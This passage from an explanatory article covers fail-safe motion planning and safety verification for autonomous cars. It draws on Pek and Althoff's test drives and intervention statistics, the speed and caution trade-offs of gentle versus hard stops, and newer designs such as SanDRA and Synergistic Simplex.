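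The car starts from a standstill, which counts as safe, so it always has a safe path to follow, by the same step-by-step argument as for the drone. Unlike the taxiing aircraft, the car can return to normal driving as soon as a new path passes the check. Pek and colleagues store the safe path in redundant memory, so the car can still follow it if the computer fails.

Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, start the fail-safe ending as late as possible so that it interferes little with normal driving. Swerving can often start later than braking. At 50 km/h, with the limits they set for their test car, moving over one lane takes about 1.2 seconds, or 17 metres, while stopping takes 28 metres. If the next lane is free, the car can therefore continue 11 metres past the last point where it could brake in time.

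A BMW 7 Series avoided a collision in all 127 test drives, which used foam dummies and simulated road users. In one test, a deliberately bad planner set random speeds and made the car weave while a foam car stood in the lane. The test car accelerated to about 36 km/h, then followed its fail-safe path and stopped just in front of the foam car. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder.

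### What the two methods leave out

The two methods protect against different failures, and a car in traffic needs protection against both. Fail-safe motion planning assumes that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, so, like the Simplex designs, it can't protect a pedestrian whom the network misses. Fallback-Safe MPC allows for a complete failure of perception, but its tests included no other moving vehicles or people.

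A stored fail-safe path offers some protection if perception suddenly fails. The path already allows for every legal movement of the road users that the car had detected, so the car can follow it without new images. This works only if the last description of the surroundings was correct, so an early alarm is essential.

The calculation also leaves out the vehicle behind when the car stays in its lane, because the method, like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, makes the driver behind responsible for the gap. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls its goal "legal safety", which means the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the rules.

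### The cost in speed and caution

A car that must always be able to stop safely sometimes has to drive more slowly or leave a larger gap. How much it must slow down or widen the gap depends partly on how hard it may brake in an emergency. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentle stop takes longer, so the car has to predict further ahead. Other road users could reach more places in that time, so the car is more likely to have to reject a path. The paper uses a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise.

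For example, suppose a pedestrian who walks at up to 2 m/s is standing 5 metres from the car's lane. At 50 km/h, a hard stop at 8 m/s² takes 1.7 seconds and a gentle stop at 4 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds, not counting delays. The pedestrian could walk 3.5 metres during the hard stop, not far enough to reach the lane, but 7 metres during the gentle one. A car that plans only gentle stops would therefore have to slow down for her even if she is waiting for a bus.

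Gentle stops protect the driver behind, but they also require more space in front. Suppose the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the automated car reacts after 0.3 seconds. At 120 km/h, the automated car needs a gap of 10 metres if its own fall-back also brakes at 8 m/s², but 79 metres if it brakes at only 4 m/s². In dense traffic, other drivers will often move into a gap of that size, and the car would then have to drop back again.

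Pek and Althoff measured how often their safety layer would intervene in ordinary traffic by running its checks on recordings of a human driver, made on four trips along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed, so an automated car would have had to follow its stored fail-safe path.

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Judged to be |
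|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain measurements | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| Software failed to find an existing safe path | 14 | Unjustified |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

The 1.64% still means frequent interventions, because the trips lasted only 23 minutes on average. At that length, the 54 unjustified failures add up to about 12 seconds. None of the unjustified interventions lasted longer than 1.75 seconds, so there must have been at least seven, or roughly 18 an hour. A car that made a full emergency stop each time would be unusable.

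These interventions would have been much milder because the car could resume normal driving as soon as a new path passed the check. The longest would have reduced the car's speed by 30%. Pek and Althoff believe that passengers would not have noticed immediately, but that seems optimistic, since a car travelling at 50 km/h would lose 15 km/h in less than two seconds. However, most of the unjustified failures came from missing right-of-way rules, which engineers can add.

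According to Althoff, quoted in TUM (2020), the safety module caused no loss of driving performance in simulations. Results from the Munich trip suggest a small but noticeable loss, at least with the software of the time. Passengers may accept this loss, since Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports user studies with an adaptive cruise control in which people felt significantly safer and more comfortable with the safety layer.

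### Newer designs

Researchers have since combined stored fall-backs with newer kinds of planners. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model makes the driving decisions and a verification program checks them against the possible movements of other road users. The program computes fail-safe solutions in parallel. On a motorway, a fail-safe solution can end with the car switching to a cruise controller that provably keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, which avoids the danger of stopping in a fast lane.

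*AutoAgent0*, the program that uses a language model to choose recovery manoeuvres, implements only part of the idea. It checks a proposed path for collisions over at least the time the car needs to stop plus half a second, which is about 4 seconds at 50 km/h and a deceleration of 4 m/s². But it doesn't require a verified stop to exist before the car sets off on the path, so its last resort is still unverified braking. It counts a recovery as successful only if the car then drives normally for five seconds.

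Researchers are still studying the problem of excessive caution. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses it directly, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews research on contingency planning.

*Synergistic Simplex* shows how much a car's ability to finish its route despite a fault depends on cooperation between the planner and the safety layer. In the CARLA tests described earlier, the car never finished because the planner found a way around the obstacle too late or not at all. In a second simulator, nuPlan, the planner sometimes began a lane change before the car reached the zone where the safety layer would brake. The safety layer could then give the planner its verified information about the obstacle in time for the planner to adjust the path. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) with the same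 type of fault.

The safety layer can also use information from the learned part of the system. In *Synergistic Simplex*, lane information from the learned part allowed the safety layer to identify some obstacles as outside the car's lane, which led to far fewer emergency stops.
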